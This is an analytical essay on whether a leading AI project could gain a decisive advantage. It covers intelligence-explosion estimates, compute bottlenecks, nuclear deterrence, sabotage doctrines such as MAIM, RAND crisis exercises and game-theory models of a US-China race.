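Estimates of the quotient vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and values above 1 for most of the other software they examined. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in 2025 that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, to model how fast a software explosion would run.

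If λ is 0.6, these quotients correspond to exponents of about 0.1 at the low end, 1.1 at the median and 1.4 at the high end. At the low end, research would slow down sharply and the capability gap between two projects would close. With an exponent of 1.1, the asymptote is ten years away if growth starts at 8.3 percent a month, as in the earlier example. If full automation made research eight times as fast from the first day, the asymptote would be 15 months away. A three-month lead might then decide a great deal, even though the exponent is only slightly above 1.

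Davidson has since examined one reason the estimates may be too high (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so they become more useful each year as companies enlarge their training runs. In a software explosion, the stock of chips would stay nearly constant, and that yearly gain would disappear.

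In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model in 2025 and uses three times as much computing on the next one in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken ten times the 2025 computing, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But if the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Davidson thinks this correction is small if companies measure progress every few months, as they probably do. It could still move an estimate across the threshold, because the estimates lie so close to it. If research input grew 2.7-fold in the same year, the first figure would give a quotient of 1.2 and the second 0.9.

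Davidson also used METR's findings to update estimates of each link in the loop (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). The first link, how much extra research labor a better model provides, looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because about two years' worth of progress on the ECI led to a surprisingly large increase in labor. Davidson made only a minor update to the second, how much that labor adds to total research effort when experiments also need chips. The third, how much progress the extra effort produces, seems a bit stronger. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

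### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the second link is that researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing one small data center would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is 1, as in Greenblatt's rule, more labor always speeds up research. When it is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and labor alone cannot push research speed past a ceiling. The table shows research speed when AI multiplies labor but compute stays fixed, using Greenblatt's weights on the two inputs.

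| Research labor multiplied by | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 6.4 | 2.2 |

The first row is roughly where Anthropic is now, and its three figures are too close to distinguish by measurement. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore rules out only the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labor hardly helps. Davidson makes a similar point, and still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

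Past data also don't settle whether research labor can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected data on research staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted total research compute, labor replaced it easily. When they counted how many experiments the compute was enough for, with each experiment near the size of the best current models, labor could hardly replace it. The same data support both results because staff and compute grew together at all four companies, so nobody has seen what happens when labor alone grows a hundredfold.

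Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies research speed by 1.6 each year even without better AI. If compute is a strong bottleneck, the number of chips a project owns would therefore matter more than whether its AI is a few weeks ahead, and the race would favor whoever can buy or build the most data centers.

### Are ideas getting harder too quickly?

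In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that proponents of the hypothesis have to show sustained accelerating growth in machine intelligence, and that their evidence falls well short. One of his arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that more computing power doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating.

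The growth equation uses β to account for ideas getting harder to find, but the size of the effect matters. In the chip industry, an 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of output. That would be ample for an explosion if transistors could do research by themselves, but they can't, so the industry kept needing more people. The example shows that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping the feedback loop, but not that AI software will do as well as chips did.

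Thorstad's other argument is better, because an efficiency index or a benchmark score may be a poor measure of how much research an AI can do. Davidson's first link addresses this worry. If two years' worth of benchmark progress really produced a large jump in useful research labor, that is direct evidence against the worry, at least for the range of abilities that AI has covered so far. The evidence is weakest for judgment, where METR's tests also found the models lagging. A project whose AI wins every benchmark but picks poor research directions would raise its scores quickly but gain less on its rivals than those scores suggest.

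### Models that anyone can buy

A feedback loop that speeds up every project equally does not help the leader. If two companies both use a publicly sold model that makes their research 1.7 times as fast, a six-month lead shrinks to three and a half months.

A model gives the leader an advantage over its rivals only if the leader keeps it to itself. If an unreleased model raised the leader's speed to 2 while the follower's stayed at 1.7, the leader would pull ahead each year by an extra 0.3 years of progress at the old pace, which the follower would need about two months to cover. The lead would take 14 months just to get back to six months. To pull away quickly, a leader needs a private model that is much better at research than anything its rivals can rent.

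How long companies hold models back before release is known in only a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Anthropic's staff were apparently using Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026, when their code output jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level, and the company published the model's system card in April. In METR's chart, two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. By dprkay's calculation, the scores in each pair differ by only about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Delays of weeks or months are far too short to produce the thirty-year gap that Kokotajlo once imagined, unless research becomes much faster than it is now.

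A company can also benefit more than its customers from a model it has released. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can. If that is even roughly right, a public model speeds up research most at the companies with the most computing power, and selling it gives away less of their advantage than it seems.

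Techniques have spread more slowly than models. If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning models made OpenAI's progress about twice as fast for about a year before Anthropic sped up too, caught up and overtook it. But people did most of the research in those years, and a company whose AI had already taken over the work might have used such a year very differently.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove details that could accelerate other developers. The company evidently thinks that its methods would help rivals, which suggests that some of its speed-up is not available to them. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The difference may mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of the field, that its earlier scores were too low, or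 that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The same eleven weeks of access at OpenAI, Google and a Chinese lab would show whether the speed-up differs between them, and how much of it comes from models that the others can't buy.

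## What rivals could do: strategic analysis and exercises

A project whose AI improved much faster than anyone else's would still face rivals with armies, spies and hackers, and it could dominate only if they were unable to stop it or chose not to. Nobody has faced such a project yet, so the evidence about how rivals would act comes from strategists' reasoning, role-playing exercises and game theory.

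The most important rivals have nuclear weapons and are relying on them more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China is building up its arsenal, France plans to enlarge its own, and President Trump has promised the United States a missile shield called the Golden Dome.

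### Disarming a nuclear power

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. A state could use it to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses good enough to stop retaliation.

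Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is almost useless in seawater, so navies have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help find them by combining data from thousands of underwater sensors, satellites and drones, and picking out faint traces that people miss. But navies could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

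Missile launchers that move by road are more exposed. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting such data. China parades its launchers, which provides pictures for training the AI. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. Again, countermeasures such as nets over roads, decoys and faster trucks are cheap.

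The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures would defeat all of these approaches. Governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, governments could move them into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defense would be even harder than a perfect first strike, because warheads can change course at random and fly among swarms of decoys. Countries can also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

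This argument is persuasive because most of the countermeasures don't require advanced AI, so a follower could use them even if it were far behind. But it holds only if the follower knows it is in danger and has time to respond.

Fearon also objects to assuming that AI could have any power physics allows, because no one could then plan against it. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but some of Fearon's limits don't depend on what we can imagine. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent AI can't know the route before the toss.

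### Why 95 percent is not enough

Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all 60 only about one time in 20, and on average three survive. With a 99 percent chance for each, it destroys all 60 about 55 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 60, its chance of missing each target must be no more than about 1 in 1,170.

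Winter-Levy pointed out that one surviving submarine, which might carry as many as 200 warheads, would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. The chances of finding each submarine would not be independent, because a flaw in the search method would probably cause the attacker to miss several together. An attack could therefore succeed completely more often than the calculation implies, but a failure would be worse because more submarines would survive.

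The attacker also cannot test a first strike on its real target. It can practice on its own submarines and check whether the foreign ones it is tracking return to port when expected, but it cannot count the ones it has never detected. Lalwani asked whether a president would trust an AI that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis. American leaders did not launch a first strike even when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

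A leader who already expected a nuclear war might attack with only a 60 percent chance of disarming the enemy. Fearon thinks such a crisis, in which each side fears that the other will strike first, is more dangerous than a premeditated attack.

### If the takeoff is fast

The countermeasures work only if countries adopt them before the leader can exploit their weaknesses. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that if AI advanced faster than other states could adapt, there would be dangerous periods of vulnerability, and a very fast takeoff would make them worse.

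A rival might not notice that such a window had opened. Everybody would see the leader covering the seabed with sensors or building a huge missile shield, but outsiders might not know if it used better AI to analyze data it already had. In a takeoff of a few months, mobile launchers and command networks would be at greater risk than submarines, because the leader could threaten launchers and networks mostly with software.

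Even then, the leader's armed forces would have to test the new methods, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking the rival into striking first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff to artificial superintelligence (ASI) lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough might not, though one would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

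A country can also prepare before the takeoff begins. If it already has decoys, disconnected command systems and well-hidden launchers, it has less to do during a three-month window. A leader's chance of disarming its rivals therefore depends partly on what those rivals do now, while the capability lead is still small.

### What deterrence does not protect

Nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest even when it is far poorer than its enemy. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion despite having 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. So a hundredfold income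 gap of the kind Sytsma simulates would not by itself let the richer bloc overthrow a nuclear-armed government.

The leader could still exploit issues over which its rivals would not risk nuclear war. It could stay ahead without invading anyone if it could keep disrupting their AI research. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that a state with AGI (artificial general intelligence) might attack rivals' AI programs to preserve its advantage. He is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, although nobody knows exactly which ones.

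The argument from deterrence has a serious gap. A leader that could quietly set back every other AI program, year after year, would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage without having to find any of its rivals' submarines. Those rivals might eventually decide that their survival was at stake and threaten nuclear war, but they would first have to recognize the pattern and then convince the leader that they meant it.

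### Sabotage before the lead matures

The follower could also attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, covertly or by physically damaging its infrastructure. Expecting this response should deter each state from making the bid.

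The proposal has some appeal when leads are short, because a project that is three months ahead falls a month behind if sabotage sets it back four. But an attack on data centers does not erase what the leader has learned, and the leader probably has copies of its models elsewhere, so the attack mainly slows its research. If λ = 0.5 in the growth equation, destroying half of the leader's chips slows its research by 29 percent.

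That might not be enough if the attack comes late. With r = 1.5, a leader already more than twice as capable as an undamaged follower with the same original k would still grow by a larger percentage. In the earlier illustration of a three-month lead, the leader passes that point in month 17, seven months before the asymptote. Sabotage therefore works best early, when the case for attacking is weakest because the gap looks harmless.

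Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Critics also object that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable, that no clear threshold marks a bid for dominance, and that the policy would itself be destabilizing. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran's nuclear program supports the doubts about effectiveness, because it had not succeeded by late 2026 even though Iran cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

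The objection about thresholds is the most damaging. A country that builds a nuclear bomb has to enrich uranium or make plutonium, but a company that automates its research can look from outside like a company with many customers. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, yet its estimate of how much AI speeds up research there differs from Anthropic's.

Still, sabotage could happen even if MAIM failed as a doctrine. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller adds in a footnote that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI to destroy the leader's more valuable one, so the threat of retaliation in kind might not deter it. It might also prefer theft to sabotage. If Chinese leaders expect to copy American AI and put it to better use, attacking the laboratories would destroy what they want to copy.

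### War from fear of falling behind

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could start a war even if nobody gained a decisive advantage. States have often gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. If leaders believe that AI will bring such a shift, they have the same motive whether or not they are right. AI also cannot be counted like missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so the balance of power would be harder to judge and both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

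Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why leaders might not attack a rival's AI program. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the program. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

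A conflict over AI is more likely to start over Taiwan than with a raid on a data center. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status. If leaders believed that AI would decide the balance of power, the stakes of any crisis there would be higher.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But if China shares these assumptions, it should be willing to take extreme risks to stop the United States from winning. So the assumptions that motivate the race also make it more likely to end in war.

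The argument depends on both sides believing that a lead in AI could be decisive, and they may not. Rendall and colleagues point out that, at least in public, China does not obviously behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If only one side believes in a decisive lead, it might gain one without a fight. That would satisfy the condition that rivals choose not to stop the leader, because they doubted the lead would be decisive rather than because they were too weak to act. The United States could hardly count on this, because its own officials repeatedly say in public that whoever wins AI wins.

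### Making an advantage harder to use

Mueller divides the ways to prevent attacks on AI programs into protecting the programs, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. These can work against each other. For example, a country might reassure its rivals by leaving its data centers open to attack, but that sacrifices protection. Mueller favors measures that help with one approach without undermining the others, such as spare capacity, fast repair and better ways of identifying attackers.

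Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a national strategy around this kind of resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against the fast-changing military capabilities that AI could give adversaries. They took the idea from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. AGI Rideout is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

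If followers become resilient, a capability lead is harder to convert into power, because the leader's cyberattacks do less damage and its new weapons meet prepared defenses. But if the leader becomes resilient, its rivals lose much of their ability to sabotage it, so a strategy that makes the United States safer could weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on and make an American lead more secure.

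A country can also gain an advantage by being more resilient to AI accidents and misuse. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, explores scenarios in which these harm some countries more than others, and finds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive ones. A country with slightly worse AI might gain on the leader because it loses less to accidents.

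### Crisis meetings about AGI

RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises to see how officials might react. Each simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because its AI had passed a threshold that the company said amounted to AGI. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the group had to recommend what the president should do.

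Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

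The participants also had to decide whether to believe the company and the intelligence reports. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage, which suggests they did not think the government could do this yet.

The exercises are good evidence that beliefs about AI and policy preferences are correlated, but weaker evidence that the beliefs caused the preferences. Participants brought their own views, and someone who already favors confronting China may find a decisive lead easier to believe in. A better test would be to tell a random half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would disappear within months. The scenario also had no Chinese team to react to the Americans' decisions.

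In one board game about the AI race, teams play rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Starting a war in a game has no real consequences, so the result probably overstates how often real governments would fight. But it shows that players who fall behind think of attacking without being told to.

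### Games on paper

Game theorists replace the players with payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI first. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- A is the payoff for being first.
- B is the payoff for being second, which the model assumes is positive.
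- c is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates, covering risks such as loss of control, misuse or war.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace is first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), minus the cost c. Abraham and colleagues don't assign numbers to these quantities, so the table uses illustrative values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. With these values, the gain from accelerating alone is 2 before subtracting c.

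| Outcome for one country | Low shared cost (c = 1) | High shared cost (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Keeps the baseline pace while the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When the shared loss is small, the countries face the same prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing see, and both accelerate. When it is large, each country wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival accelerates is below one in three. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

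Believing that the leader will gain a decisive advantage makes the dilemma more likely in the model. If being first is worth 100 instead of 10, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 2 to 24.5, and the shared cost must exceed that gain before holding back makes sense. The model understates this effect by assuming that B, the payoff for second place, is positive, since a country that expected to be dominated would give second place a negative payoff. But the model also assumes the same cost whether one country accelerates or both do, which understates the case for holding back if a two-sided race is more dangerous.

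Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If both hold back, each earns an interim return C, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. Holding back is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

With the low shared cost, the bracket equals 1. C then needs to exceed F by only 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but by 1 if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer, which is also when people worry most about the race. The condition also requires the cautious country to earn more in the meantime than a country that races ahead, which is doubtful when faster developers get the customers. Threatening to accelerate forever if the other side accelerates can help, provided that AGI is far enough away and mutual restraint earns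 more than mutual racing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a harsher choice, in which the two countries either cooperate or sabotage each other. The payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. A country that cared only about its own growth would have no reason to sabotage a cooperative rival if cooperation maximized that growth, so the payoffs must either reward getting ahead of the rival or count growth for both countries together.

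Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating risks to everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. Repetition can thus support restraint in one of the two RAND models but increases instability in the other.

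Other analysts reach the opposite conclusion about the basic game. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone and races only because it doubts the other. These conclusions follow from the values each analysis assigns to winning, losing and disaster. Nobody has measured how national leaders value these outcomes, and the leaders themselves may not know.

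The size of the first-mover advantage is an input to the games, and in the RAND exercises it was an opinion that participants brought with them. The exercises and games therefore help explain why governments that believe in a decisive lead would take greater risks, but they do not test whether such a lead is possible. A RAND paper on American strategy lists that question among five main uncertainties, as reported in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). According to the paper, acting alone may be sensible if the United States could gain a decisive advantage and keep it. If AI spreads too easily for that, no country will be able to dictate terms to the others.
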